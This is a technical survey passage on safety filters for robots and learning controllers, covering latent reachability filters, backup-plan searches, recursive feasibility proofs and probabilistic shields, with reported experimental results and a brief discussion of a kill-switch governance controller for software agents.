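### Latent safety filters

*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) applied this method to robots that work from images. Its latent safety filter starts from a world model and a failure classifier like those in the previous section. An encoder compresses each observation into a list of numbers called the latent state. The classifier's output serves as the margin. Reinforcement learning then trains a value function and a fallback policy together, using futures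 that the world model generates.

The value function is trained entirely inside the world model, so the robot does not have to cause any more accidents during training. Each generated future starts from a recorded observation. In one experiment, each future lasted only 25 steps, to limit how far the predictions drifted from the training data. At run time, the world model predicts the latent state that would follow the proposed action. The filter allows the action if the value of that state is above ε, and otherwise uses the fallback policy's action.

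The first test was a simulated car that had to avoid a circular obstacle, a problem small enough to solve exactly on a grid. Nakamura and colleagues trained the image-based filter on 2,000 recordings of random driving, and trained a comparison filter that received the car's true position and the exact margin. The image-based filter classified 97.6% of states correctly, and the comparison filter 98.0%. The image-based filter wrongly labeled 0.3% of all states safe and 2.1% unsafe, while the comparison filter wrongly labeled 1.1% safe and 0.8% unsafe. The researchers also ran each filter's fallback policy from 250 states where an exact controller stays safe. The image-based filter's policy avoided the obstacle from 240 of them, and the comparison filter's policy from 246.

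When the world model was retrained on recordings in which the car only drove straight or turned left, the new filter classified states as unsafe if avoiding the obstacle required a right turn. This error is cautious because the recordings left out a way to escape. Leaving out a way to fail is more dangerous, since the filter can only protect against outcomes that the world model can predict.

In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones, which it could touch and tilt but not knock over. In one recorded failure, the value function was already negative at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip, but the classifier detected nothing until they had fallen at step 28. Over 50 runs, the filter reduced the share of runs with a fallen block from 36% to 20% and raised the success rate from 64% to 80%. At its stricter setting, a rival method that estimates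 the risk of a violation still had violations in 22% of runs and completed the task in only 8%.

The last test used a real robot arm and an open bag of Skittles. The training data consisted of 1,000 recordings of random movements, 150 of safe lifts and 150 of spills. The researchers created an unsafe task policy by training it on demonstrations with a secretly sealed bag, which could be lifted from the wrong end without spilling. This policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and 4 of 15 with it, and three of those four spills were of a single Skittle each. A well-trained policy spilled one Skittle in 15 runs both with and without the filter, so the filter did not hinder it.

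The same filter also prevented spills when the Skittles bags were other colours and when the tablecloth was black. It failed with two of the three kinds of M&M's bag, which are stiffer and hold sweets of a different weight. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the encoder recognised the new bags as similar, but that the world model could not predict how they would move.

### Switching to the fallback or adjusting the action

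The filter for the Skittles bag switches completely to the fallback policy when an action fails the check. The alternative is to change the proposed action as little as possible. Oh, Lidard and colleagues (2025), in *Safety with Agency*, built a filter of this kind at Princeton for people driving in a racing simulator. At each step it solves

minimise ‖u − u_human‖² subject to Q(x, u) ≥ κV(x),

where u_human is the driver's input and Q(x, u) is the safety value if the car takes action u now and acts as safely as possible afterwards. They set κ to 0.7, so one action can use up at most 30% of the remaining safety value. If V and Q are exact, the problem always has a solution in the safe set, because the safest action has Q = V. This gives the filter recursive feasibility.

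In the example of the car and the wall, holding a speed of 20 m/s for a tenth of a second uses up 2 m of spare distance. A switching filter allows this until less than 2 m is left, then brakes fully at 5 m/s². With κ = 0.7, the other filter starts braking gently once the spare distance falls below about 6.7 m. With 4 m left, it requires a deceleration of about 2 m/s².

Oh and colleagues tested both filters, which used the same learned value function, with 83 people. The minimal-change filter was used by 29 drivers and the switching filter by 29, while 25 drove with no filter. The minimal-change filter intervened more often (30.3% of the time against 19.7%), but its average change to the driver's input was smaller (0.184 against 0.305, where steering, throttle and brake each ran from −1 to 1). Drivers with this filter reported significantly more control, smoothness and satisfaction than those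 with the switching filter.

The safety results were less clear. Compared with no filter, the minimal-change filter significantly reduced overall failures and the number of times drivers left the track, but not collisions with the other car. Its safety advantage over the switching filter was not significant. The study is therefore good evidence that drivers prefer small corrections, but not that small corrections are safer.

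A minimal-change filter also needs a more informative value function than a switching filter, because it has to compare many alternative actions rather than judge whether one proposed action is acceptable. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why ordinary latent filters compare actions poorly. A classifier trained on yes-or-no labels gives every safe state almost the same high margin, which drops abruptly at the edge of the failure set, so the value function hardly distinguishes a slightly risky action from a safe one. Training also uses mostly the fallback policy's cautious actions, so the value function is inaccurate for the actions that a task policy proposes.

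They added a training penalty that smooths the margin without extra labels, and trained the value function on a mixture of task and fallback behaviour. They then tested the filters on a real arm lifting the Skittles bag, with 60 trials for each:

| | Spilled | Did not lift the bag | Lifted it safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switching | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Minimal change, ordinary margin | 0% | 62% | 38% |
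| Minimal change, smoothed margin | 0% | 20% | 80% |

All three filters prevented every spill, but with two of them, the tasks that would have ended in spills went unfinished instead. The minimal-change rule affected these totals only once the margin was smooth enough for it to use.

Small changes to each action can add up to a large change in the task. Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, tested filters on robot policies learned from demonstrations, in three simulated tasks with a moving obstacle. Without a filter, the policies completed 91% of runs but were not safe. With a minimal-change filter based on a control barrier function, they completed 4%. Römer and colleagues attribute the drop to the filter pushing the robot off its path into states that its training data did not cover. Their own filter keeps the robot on its intended path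 and only slows or stops it. With this filter, the policies completed 69% to 72% of runs, depending on whether the safety rule allowed gentle contact. This approach only works if stopping along the path is safe, which it would not be for an aeroplane in flight.

### Sources of error

A learned check can be wrong because of its labels, world model, value function or fallback policy. Improving one does not fix the others, and a single success rate does not show which one caused the error.

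Label errors change the failure set, and they are more common when failures are harder to see. In the simulated car experiment by Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, the failure classifiers had F1 scores of 0.98 to 0.99. F1 accounts for both missed failures and false alarms, and a perfect classifier scores 1. The vision-language models in the previous section's tabletop test were far less reliable.

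Testing whether the value function satisfies the Bellman equation cannot reveal a label error. In the four-state example, the values based on the misread margin satisfy the equation exactly.

Cao and Bansal (2026) showed in *When World Models Lie* that the same is true of errors in the world model. They trained several filters on normal driving in a simulated car, then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. All the existing filters they tested let the car collide. One of them becomes stricter when the value function differs from its training target, but this difference stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the zone, because the value function was consistent with the incorrect world model.

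Cao and Bansal instead compare each predicted latent state with the one the encoder infers from the next observation. When recent predictions have been poor, their filter uses the lowest value in a wider region around the new prediction. They tested it in 480 runs on a real robot arm that had to tip a tomato into a bin. When the filters received delayed images, theirs rescued twice as many failing runs as the best older filter. The method can react only after it observes a prediction error, so it may be too late if the first error causes the accident.

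Errors in physical properties can matter more than errors in position. In simulated manipulation tasks, *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026) measured how well a model-based filter selected safe actions. The filter scored 0.64 to 0.69 when the model's friction value was wrong by 10%, and 0.82 when positions were wrong by about 9 mm.

The encoder can also discard information that the check needs. If it gives a safe state and an unsafe one the same latent state, the filter has to treat them alike, however well the rest of it is trained. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) measure this problem in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* by dividing recorded latent states and actions into groups of similar cases. They define the overlap as the share of safe cases whose group also contains a hazard. If 300 of 1,000 safe cases are in such groups, the overlap is 30%, and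 a filter that makes one decision per group must reject at least those 300 to reject every recorded hazard.

An experiment in a visual navigation task compared three ways of using the safety labels: training a classifier on top of a finished world model, training the world model itself on the labels too, and training a separate encoder just for safety. The separate encoder had the lowest overlap. When all three filters were calibrated to the same limit on accepted hazards, its filter also rejected the fewest safe actions and reached the most goals. However, no encoder can recover information that the camera did not record.

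The learned value function can be wrong even if the labels and the model are perfect. The simulated car from the first latent-filter experiment provides a rare measurement of this error. The filter that used the true position and exact margin had no label or encoder errors, yet it misclassified 1.9% of states. The image-based filter misclassified 2.4%, so most of its error in this simple task may have come from learning the value function. That proportion could be very different for a bag of sweets, where nobody can calculate the correct values.

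Estimation is difficult partly because standard training looks only one step ahead. Each estimate depends on the current estimate for the next state, which may itself be wrong, and each update carries information about a failure back by only one step. Chen and colleagues instead train on the worst margin over stretches of random length. On humanoid robots, this located the boundary of the safe set more accurately than one-step training did. Training can also be unstable. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) reports results from the best version of each filter saved during training, so an engineer without a reliable way to pick that version may get worse results.

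The racing filter works around an inaccurate value function by limiting which actions it considers. When Oh and colleagues searched all possible actions for the one closest to the driver's input, the filter was not safe enough. They got near-zero failures by considering only actions on the line between the driver's input and the fallback policy's action. The chosen action may be further from what the driver wanted, but the search has fewer chances to find an action that the value function wrongly rates as safe.

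Finally, the fallback policy may be weaker than the value function assumes. The Bellman equation takes the best action at every future step, but the robot can only follow the policy it has. In the four-state example, V(A) is 2, but a fallback policy that moves from A to B will still fail. A poor fallback can also cause more failures than having none. *SafeExplorer* (2026) reports that training a simulated walking robot with the weakest recovery controllers led to about three times as many falls as training without a recovery controller. It recommends measuring how often a controller recovers the robot before using it in training.

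A designer can also judge safety by the robot's actual fallback policy. Mootz and colleagues run the fallback after each recorded action and label the action safe only if the fallback avoids failure and reaches a region where it can stay safe. With such labels, a weak fallback makes the filter reject more actions rather than approve ones from which the robot cannot recover.

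## Searching for a backup plan before acting

Before it acts, the system can simulate the proposed action and search for a safe, finite sequence of further actions that ends somewhere it can safely stay. It goes ahead only if it finds one. An engineer can see from this sequence how the system would stay safe, whereas a value function gives only a number.

The car from the earlier examples brakes at 5 m/s² and is travelling at 20 m/s with a wall 60 m ahead. The task policy proposes holding this speed for one second. In simulation, the car covers 20 m, brakes fully over the next 40 m and stops just at the wall. A stationary car can stay where it is, so five seconds of simulation are enough to show that the car can avoid a collision indefinitely.

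*Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper* (2025) points out that a planner's trajectory can obey every constraint and still end in a state from which a violation will follow. If a wall is 50 m ahead, a plan to hold 20 m/s for two seconds breaks no constraint, but it leaves the car 10 m from the wall, still moving at 20 m/s. The backup plan therefore has to end in a resting set, a region within the constraints where a known policy can keep the system indefinitely. The resting set can be small, such as the states in which a robot stands still. The robot can reach it from a much larger set of states, which nobody has to compute in advance.

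If the model and the constraints are right, finding a backup plan proves that the system will still be in the safe set after the proposed action. The search can fail even when a safe continuation exists, because the continuation may be longer than the search allows or the search may miss it. Under the same assumptions, the check can therefore reject safe actions but not approve unsafe ones, whereas a learned value function can make both mistakes. Like any feasibility check, the search can still miss failures that the constraints don't list.

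### Three search algorithms

Model predictive shielding tests a single backup policy. Banerjee, Rahmani and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe the basic algorithm:

1. Predict the state that would follow the proposed action.
2. Simulate the backup policy from that state for N steps.
3. If the simulation reaches a safe equilibrium, execute the proposed action. Otherwise, execute the backup policy's action from the current state.

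The algorithm in *gatekeeper* (Agrawal, Chen and Panagou, 2022) also uses a fixed backup policy, but it searches for when to switch to it. It simulates candidate trajectories that follow an ordinary planner's trajectory until some switching time, then run the backup policy. A candidate is valid if it stays within the known safe region and ends in the resting set. The algorithm commits to the valid candidate with the latest switching time, and the robot always follows the most recently committed trajectory. According to *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026), a review of such methods, this choice of switching time separates gatekeeper from model predictive shielding, which fixes the time in advance.

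Suppose the car's planner outputs a plan to hold 20 m/s for the next three seconds, with the wall 60 m away. The car would travel 100 m before stopping if it braked after three seconds and 80 m if it braked after two, so both candidates fail. Braking after one second would stop it within 60 m, which is valid, so the car commits to holding its speed for one second and then braking. If no later search finds a better plan, it brakes on schedule without a new decision.

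A predictive safety filter searches over whole sequences of actions instead of relying on one backup policy. In the version by Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, the filter solves the following problem at each step:

minimise ‖u_proposed − u₀‖ over u₀, …, u_{N−1},

subject to x_{i+1} = f(x_i, u_i), every x_i and u_i within its limits, and x_N in the resting set.

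If the smallest difference is zero, the proposed action is the first step of a safe plan and the filter passes it unchanged. Otherwise, the filter substitutes the closest action that begins a safe plan. It executes only that action and solves the problem again at the next step.

Wabersich and Zeilinger tested the filter on a simulated pendulum that a weak motor has to swing from hanging (0°) to upright (180°) without going past 185° on one side or −60° on the other. Each 20-step plan had to end with the pendulum within 30° of hanging and moving at no more than 30° per second. With the filter, a simple learning algorithm got the pendulum upright after eight episodes, or 30 seconds of operation, without breaking a limit, but it broke the limits when it ran without the filter. The filter also intervened less often as new data improved its model.

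A predictive safety filter's wider search can find manoeuvres that a shield whose only backup policy is braking would miss. For example, it can steer a car into an empty lane when the car is too close to a stopped lorry to brake. However, the filter must solve a difficult optimisation problem at every step, while gatekeeper needs only a few simulations, which can run in parallel. In simulations by Agrawal and colleagues, gatekeeper was about 3 to 10 times faster than model predictive control, the general technique of repeatedly optimising a plan and executing its first step.

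### Why a plan still exists at the next step

This check would be of little use if the system could pass it and then have no plan a moment later. *Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) gives the standard proof that this cannot happen. Suppose the filter has found a plan u₀, …, u_{N−1} that visits the states x₀, …, x_N, and the system executes u₀.

1. If the model is exact, the system is now at x₁, and the remaining actions u₁, …, u_{N−1} will take it through x₂, …, x_N.
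2. The filter has already checked all these states against the constraints, so they are still acceptable.
3. The last state, x_N, is in the resting set. By definition, some action u_f keeps the system in that set for one more step.

The sequence u₁, …, u_{N−1}, u_f is therefore a valid plan of the full length N. The same argument applies at every later step, which gives the filter recursive feasibility. In steps of one second, the car's plans look like this:

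| | 1st second | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan made 60 m from the wall | hold speed | brake | brake | brake | brake |
| Shifted plan, 40 m from the wall | brake | brake | brake | brake | stay stopped |

The proof does not guarantee that the task policy's proposals will pass the check. At 40 m, a proposal to hold speed for another second fails, leaving only the shifted plan.

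The third step requires a resting set that the system never has to leave. Wabersich and Zeilinger's 2018 filter only requires a known policy that keeps the system within the constraints when started from the resting set, even if the system leaves the set along the way. The pendulum leaves the set if it is 30° from hanging and still moving outwards, because it swings a little further before it comes back. An extra step at the end of the plan might therefore finish outside the resting set. So if the filter finds no full-length plan, it searches for one that is a step shorter, and the rest of the old plan always qualifies. When no steps remain, the pendulum is in the resting set and the known policy takes over.

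### When a constraint changes midway

The second step of the proof assumes that a state the filter accepted a moment ago is still acceptable. A learned or revised constraint can break this assumption.

In the earlier case of an unlisted obstacle 50 m ahead, the check lets the car hold its speed for too long. After one second, an updated classifier recognises the obstacle, which is now 30 m away. The rest of the stored plan would hit it, and so would every other plan.

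A revision can also rule out the stored plan without making the car unsafe. If the classifier finds an obstacle after half a second, 55 m from the starting point and 45 m from the car, the stored plan fails because it needs another 50 m. Braking at once would still stop the car with 5 m to spare. The theorem no longer guarantees a plan in this case, so the system has to search again and might not find one.

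Agrawal and colleagues state two conditions that their guarantee places on the map a robot builds as it moves. Every state the robot perceives as safe must be safe, and new information must never reclassify it as unsafe. The earlier robot that treats unmapped space as forbidden can satisfy both conditions, because exploring a static building only adds free space. A neural-network classifier that sometimes misses hazards violates the first condition. Retraining it can violate the second, even for states with no new data, because training changes the network's output everywhere.

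A retrained classifier may forbid a state on the stored plan even though nothing in the world has changed. Either the old version wrongly allowed that state and the plan was never safe, or the new version wrongly forbids it and the plan is still safe, but the system cannot verify this. A person can also change the constraint deliberately, as with the table-sweeping robot whose forbidden corner differs from day to day. In that case neither version is wrong, but a plan that was safe under yesterday's instruction may violate today's.

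An engineer could make the theorem hold again by keeping the old constraint in force until the system comes to rest. This makes sense for a change of preference that can wait, but if the system has just detected an obstacle, it would mean driving into it. In that case it is better to search under the new constraint at once and have a procedure ready in case no plan exists.

### Reserves against model error

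The first step of the proof assumes an exact model, which no real system has. Engineers compensate by tightening the constraints, and they tighten them more for later parts of the plan.

Suppose the car can travel up to 0.5 m further each second than the model predicts. A five-second plan must then leave 0.5 m of clearance after one second, 1 m after two, and so on up to 2.5 m after five. After the first second, the car may be 0.5 m too far forward, but each remaining point of the plan is now one second nearer and needs 0.5 m less clearance, so the rest of the plan still passes. Adding a second at the end to make a new five-second plan may fail, because the stopped car might have only 2 m of clearance when it needs 2.5 m. This is another reason to accept a shorter plan.

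A controller that corrects its errors along the way needs a smaller reserve. Wabersich and Zeilinger reduce every limit at step i by a fraction

εᵢ = ε(1 − √ρⁱ)/(1 − √ρ),

where ε sets the size of the reserve. The number ρ, between 0 and 1, describes how quickly feedback can bring the system back to its planned path, and a smaller ρ means faster correction. For the pendulum they used ε = 0.02 and ρ = 0.99. Ten steps into a plan, this takes about 20% off each limit, so the pendulum may swing to about 149° instead of 185°. By step 20 the reduction is 38%, and the resting set shrinks from 30° either side of hanging to about 19°. With the same settings, a plan of 58 steps would have no room left at all. A longer search is therefore not always more permissive, because the reserve grows with the length of the plan.

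For any ε above zero, the reserve can provably absorb some level of model error. If the errors stay below that level with a given probability, and the filter finds a plan at the start, the system stays within its constraints at all times with at least that probability. To keep the errors small enough, the filter also rejects plans that pass through regions where its model is too uncertain.

Disturbances can also leave a system stuck. Agrawal and colleagues describe a check that requires a tube around each planned path, wide enough to contain all likely deviations, to fit inside the safe region. This is enough for safety, but if a disturbance pushes the robot to the edge of its tube, a new tube drawn around that position may extend outside the safe region. The robot then cannot commit to any new plan and stays in its resting set permanently. They solve this by placing the resting set somewhat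 further from danger than safety alone requires, to leave room for the next tube.

A reserve can also make up for small errors in a learned constraint. If a classifier places the wall 1 m too far away, a car with 2.5 m of clearance still stops in time, as long as model error has not used up the clearance.

### What filtering costs

A backup policy usually ignores the task. Banerjee and colleagues measure the resulting loss, which they call recovery regret. Whenever the backup policy takes over, they compare the best reward available from that state with the best available after the backup policy's action, and average the difference over the states the system visits. A robot that stops in front of an obstacle it could have driven around has high recovery regret.

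Banerjee and colleagues' dynamic version of the shield keeps the same test, but when a proposal fails, a planner looks several steps ahead for the most rewarding sequence of actions. It considers only states from which the backup policy could still bring the robot to rest, and uses the task policy's estimates for rewards beyond that horizon. If the planner finds nothing, the backup policy takes over. Banerjee and colleagues prove that with enough search, the regret shrinks exponentially as the planner looks further ahead.

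Across 13 simulated tasks, the dynamic shield intervened 76% less often than the ordinary one, and the policies trained with it earned 29% more reward. The difference was largest in one of the hardest tasks, where a robot had to pass through openings in two thick rotating walls. The ordinary shield intervened about 240 times per episode and the dynamic one 24 times. With the ordinary shield, most robots never got past the first wall, because the shield kept pushing them back and the policy never learned what to do on the other side. However, the method assumes a perfect model with no randomness, and the planner took an average of 0.4 seconds per step when it was needed, in which time a car at 20 m/s covers 8 m.

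A more general result suggests that filtering need not reduce performance in the long run. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, consider a perfect filter, which replaces every unsafe action with a safe one and never changes a safe action. They prove that a policy trained to be optimal with this filter in place, and then used with the same filter, earns as much as the best policy that never fails. The core of the argument is short:

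1. A policy that only ever takes safe actions passes through the filter unchanged, so it earns the same reward with the filter as without it.
2. Any other policy becomes a safe policy once the filter has corrected it, so it cannot earn more than the best safe policy.

The theorem covers the final result of training, not how long training takes. It also requires a filter that recognises every safe action. A search for backup plans fails this requirement if it rejects safe actions because it finds no plan for them. If the best way to do the task depends on those actions, further training will not recover the lost performance.

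The theorem implies that training finds the best policy the filter allows. When the specification is incomplete, the filter allows some actions that lead to unlisted failures. If those actions earn more reward, a successful learning algorithm will find and use them. Training inside the filter can therefore make a missing constraint matter more than it would for a policy with no incentive to take those actions.

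Oh and colleagues tested two approximate filters in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated tasks for safe reinforcement learning. A small car had to reach a goal without touching pillars or walls, or drive quickly around a circle inside a square wall. Both filters used the same learned fallback policy and value function. The value-based filter judged each proposed action using the value function alone. The rollout-based filter simulated the proposed action followed by the fallback policy, and accepted the action only if the car stopped safely.

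The rollout-based filter had no safety violations in five training runs of each task. The value-based filter had some, though fewer than two comparison methods without filters. In the goal task, policies trained with either filter earned about the same reward as those trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. In the circle task, the rollout-based filter led to faster learning and a higher final reward than the value-based one. Oh and colleagues suggest that the rollout-based filter kept the car from wasting training time on attempts that would have ended at the wall.

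The comparison is informative because both filters used the same neural networks. An error in the value function can make the value-based filter approve an unsafe action. The rollout-based filter simulates the fallback policy and rejects the action if a poor policy fails to stop the simulated car. The result still depends on the simulation matching what the car will really do, and on nothing being able to hit a stationary car.

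### Where it is safe to stop

Most of these examples use standing still as the resting set. This works for a parked car but not for one stopped in a motorway lane, where the next driver may not react in time, so the plan might have to end on the hard shoulder. If the nearest usable stretch is 600 m away, reaching it at 20 m/s takes 30 seconds, and a search covering only the next five seconds will reject every action. The engineer then needs to search further ahead or use a different resting set, such as driving steadily at a safe distance from the other cars.

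Agrawal and colleagues consider a drone that traces the edge of a spreading wildfire. Hovering is not a safe backup because the fire will eventually spread beneath the drone. Their backup policy instead flies directly away from the fire, and the resting set consists of states in which the drone is far enough from the fire and moving away from it fast enough. This keeps the drone safe if it can fly faster than the fire can spread and the designer knows an upper limit on the fire's speed. Their model does not include a battery. A real drone cannot fly forever, so its plan would have to end at a landing site that the fire will not reach. Agrawal and colleagues name the need for a backup policy and a resting set as the main limitation of their method, because some systems and environments have neither.

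An incomplete specification is especially harmful here because the filter relies on the resting set for every plan. If nobody has listed "do not block the fire exit", a robot may treat the space in front of the exit as a good place to stop. Any plan that ends there then passes the check, and the robot may stay there indefinitely.

For software agents, the usual resting state is a halt. Marín and Chaudhary, whose example of split bank transfers appeared earlier, prove that the controller in their governance system always has an admissible action. The controller adjusts limits on the agent's behaviour, such as how far its pattern of tool calls may drift from normal. It may keep the current limits, tighten them or activate a kill switch called STOP, but it may never loosen them. The proof has three steps:

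1. The definition makes STOP admissible in every state, so the set of admissible actions is never empty.
2. The definition of the region in which the system must remain includes every state after STOP.
3. The controller can therefore keep its current limits until the agent reaches the edge of normal operation, and then activate STOP. The system never leaves the region.

The proof is valid, but it depends entirely on the assumption that stopping is acceptable. If every stopped car counted as safe, the same argument would show that a car is always safe because its driver can always brake. Marín and Chaudhary themselves call the theorem "deliberately weak". It does not show that the agent can keep operating normally without STOP. The agent could do so only if tightening the limits counteracted its drift quickly enough, and Marín and Chaudhary leave testing this condition to later work. They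 also do not model what happens after STOP, when a person takes over.

Whether stopping is safe depends on what the agent has already done. If it has closed a company's old bank account but not yet opened the new one, stopping may leave the staff unpaid. To continue safely, the agent would have to finish the change or reverse it, so a check that treats STOP as always safe would miss the danger of closing the old account before opening the new one.

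### When the search finds nothing

If the search finds no new plan but the last one is still valid, the system can carry out the rest of it. All three algorithms have a version of this rule. Gatekeeper keeps the robot on its committed trajectory, the 2018 predictive safety filter shortens its horizon, and model predictive shielding runs its backup policy.

This does not help if an unexpectedly strong disturbance, an unsafe starting state or a revised constraint has made the last plan fail too. A predictive safety filter's optimisation problem then has no solution, so the filter returns no action.

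Wabersich and Zeilinger deal with this by relaxing the constraints as little as possible. They replace each constraint c(x) ≤ 0 with c(x) ≤ ξ, where the slack ξ is how far the plan may violate the constraint. At each step, the system first finds the plan with the smallest total slack, then runs the usual filter with the constraints relaxed by that amount. Only constraints on the state can be relaxed, because limits on the system's actions, such as maximum braking force, are physical.

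Suppose a rule requires the car to stay at least 10 m from the wall. The car is travelling at 20 m/s and is 45 m away. It needs 40 m to stop, so every plan breaks the rule and the ordinary filter returns no plan. The relaxed problem still has a solution. The car brakes fully, stops 5 m from the wall and, if it can reverse, backs away to 10 m.

Simple relaxation always produces an action, but it does not guarantee that the system will return to a state where the original problem has a solution. To get this guarantee, Wabersich and Zeilinger tighten the constraints along the plan and add a control barrier function at its end. The smallest total slack is then

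h(x) = min (α ξ_N + Σ ‖ξᵢ‖),

where the sum covers all steps before the last and α weights the slack at the end. This function is zero where a plan without violations exists and positive elsewhere. They prove that it decreases at each step while it is positive, so the system moves back towards the states where it is zero. They call h a predictive control barrier function. It plays a similar role to a safety value function, and they suggest training a neural network to approximate it when the exact calculation is too slow.

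This kind of recovery makes sense for constraints that a system can violate slightly and survive, such as a minimum distance. It is less useful for a collision, where the first centimetre of violation may do most of the harm. It also needs constraints that measure how serious a violation is, and a classifier trained on yes-or-no labels gives little information about this. If the constraints have different units, the designer has to decide how to weigh a metre of one violation against a degree or a dollar of another.

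Errors in a learned constraint can also send the recovery in the wrong direction. Suppose the car can no longer stop in its lane. The learned constraint wrongly marks the empty verge on one side as forbidden, and there is a cyclist on the other side. The relaxed problem treats both constraints as real, so the car will steer towards the cyclist if that requires slightly less slack than crossing the verge.

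## Safe-action sets when the environment's probabilities are unknown

A search for a backup plan can prove that an action is safe if the model predicts the result of each action to within a bounded error. Outcomes are often more random than that. A load may slip, or another vehicle may turn either way, and sometimes no plan is certain to avoid failure. The designer then has to decide how much risk to accept.

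A shield calculates the risk of every action in a model with finitely many states and removes the actions whose risk is too high. The calculation needs the probabilities of each action's possible outcomes. If the designer has to estimate these from a limited number of trials, the shield may allow the wrong actions.

### From worst cases to risk limits

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapts shields, which came from earlier work on enforcing rules in running systems, to reinforcement learning. The designer writes a safety rule in temporal logic, for example that a valve must stay open for at least three seconds after opening. A program translates the rule into an automaton, which tracks the relevant history.

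The designer also supplies a simplified, finite model that includes everything the real environment might do. A program then solves a game in which the environment plays against the system. The shield allows an action only if the system can still follow the rule afterwards, whatever the environment does.

This worst-case approach can rule out every action. In a busy warehouse, any action may lead to a collision if every other vehicle moves in the worst possible way. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) therefore assigns probabilities to the other vehicles' movements instead of treating the vehicles as opponents. The model becomes a Markov decision process, which specifies the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′.

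Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of an action as the probability of eventually breaking the rule if the system takes that action now and acts as safely as possible afterwards:

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · m(s′).

The sum is over all possible next states s′, and m(s′) is the lowest achievable probability of failure from s′. If the system has already failed, m(s′) equals 1.

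Suppose a warehouse robot carrying glassware can take three routes, and the rule is not to break any glass:

- The detour is always safe, so its risk is 0.
- The shortcut crosses rough floor and breaks glass 4% of the time, so its risk is 4%.
- On the ramp, the load starts to tip 20% of the time. Once it is tipping, even the best action breaks glass 30% of the time, so the risk is 0.2 × 0.3 = 6%.

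With a 5% limit, the shield masks the ramp and leaves the other two routes. With a limit of 0, only the detour remains.

A fixed limit does not guarantee recursive feasibility. If the load tips for some other reason, every action has a risk of at least 30%, so none passes. Pranger and Könighofer's shield then allows only the least risky actions. Jansen and colleagues use a relative limit, which allows an action if δ · risk(s, a) is no greater than the lowest risk available. With δ = 0.5, the robot may take actions up to twice as risky as the safest one. At least one action always passes this limit, but it may be very dangerous.

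The risks are computed automatically, but the designer has to supply the model and its probabilities, the safety rule, the limit, and a function that translates sensor readings into states of the model. A shield that corrects actions after the task policy has chosen them also needs a rule for picking replacements. The designer can leave out of the model whatever doesn't affect safety, which made the models in Jansen and colleagues' experiments at least ten orders of magnitude smaller than the full ones. Even so, Pranger and Könighofer's software has to list every state explicitly, so it works only for small models.

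### Small risks add up

The 5% limit applies to each decision separately. Because the risk calculation assumes that the robot acts as safely as possible after the current action, the shortcut has a 4% risk on every trip, and the shield always allows it. Over 20 trips, the chance of breaking something is 1 − 0.96²⁰, or about 56%.

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by giving the system a risk budget for the whole task. The expected budget after an action, counting a failure as 1, must not exceed the budget before it. If the robot starts with 5% and takes the shortcut, its remaining budget b must satisfy

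0.04 × 1 + 0.96 × b ≤ 0.05,

so b is at most about 1%. That is too little for a second shortcut, and the robot has to take the detour from then on. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that a permitted choice always remains, so this shield does have recursive feasibility.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) divides the total risk among the steps instead, so a limit of 5% over 20 steps becomes 0.25% per step. The method resembles model predictive shielding, but it learns how the system moves with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that attaches an uncertainty to each prediction. It allows an action only if the backup plan is likely enough to work.

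### Estimating the probabilities

Jansen and colleagues estimated the probability of each move by other vehicles by counting how often the vehicles made it in similar situations. This gives a point estimate, a single number for each probability. A robust shield instead computes a range for each probability and assumes the worst values within it.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use the Clopper–Pearson interval. Its 95% upper limit is the failure probability at which so few failures would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the lower limit works the same way in the other direction. For the robot's shortcut and a 5% risk limit, the two kinds of shield compare as follows:

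| Breakages | Trials | Estimate | 95% interval | Point-estimate shield | Robust shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 4% | 1.1% to 9.9% | allows | rejects |
| 200 | 5,000 | 4% | 3.5% to 4.6% | allows | allows |

If the measured rate is 4%, the upper limit falls below 5% only after about 1,900 trials. With 100 trials, the robust shield rejects the shortcut because the true risk could be far higher than 4%, although it may well be 4%.

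A real model contains many probabilities, and the guarantee requires all their intervals to be right at once. For 95% overall confidence with 1,000 intervals, each may be wrong only 0.005% of the time. The upper limit then rises to about 18% for 4 breakages in 100 trials and to about 5.2% for 200 in 5,000, so even with the larger sample the robust shield rejects the shortcut again.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that if all the intervals contain the true probabilities, every policy that obeys the shield stays within the risk limit in the real environment. They tested the shields in two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world and Pacman, using 10 to 20,000 samples for each action in each state. The point-estimate shield often earned high rewards, but it frequently exceeded the risk limit with small and moderate samples. The robust shields stayed within the limit and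 earned more as the number of samples increased. In a slippery version of Pacman, however, small samples left the intervals so wide that no robust shield could meet the limit.

The measurements are weak evidence about small risks, so the case for the robust shield rests mainly on the proof. Each test used 15 episodes, averaged over three training runs, and even 45 episodes without a failure would be compatible with a failure rate of nearly 8%.

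### Outcomes that nobody has observed

One of the robust shields in these experiments was given the set of possible transitions in advance, and the other had to learn this too. The second shield's task is harder because no number of trials can prove that a transition is impossible.

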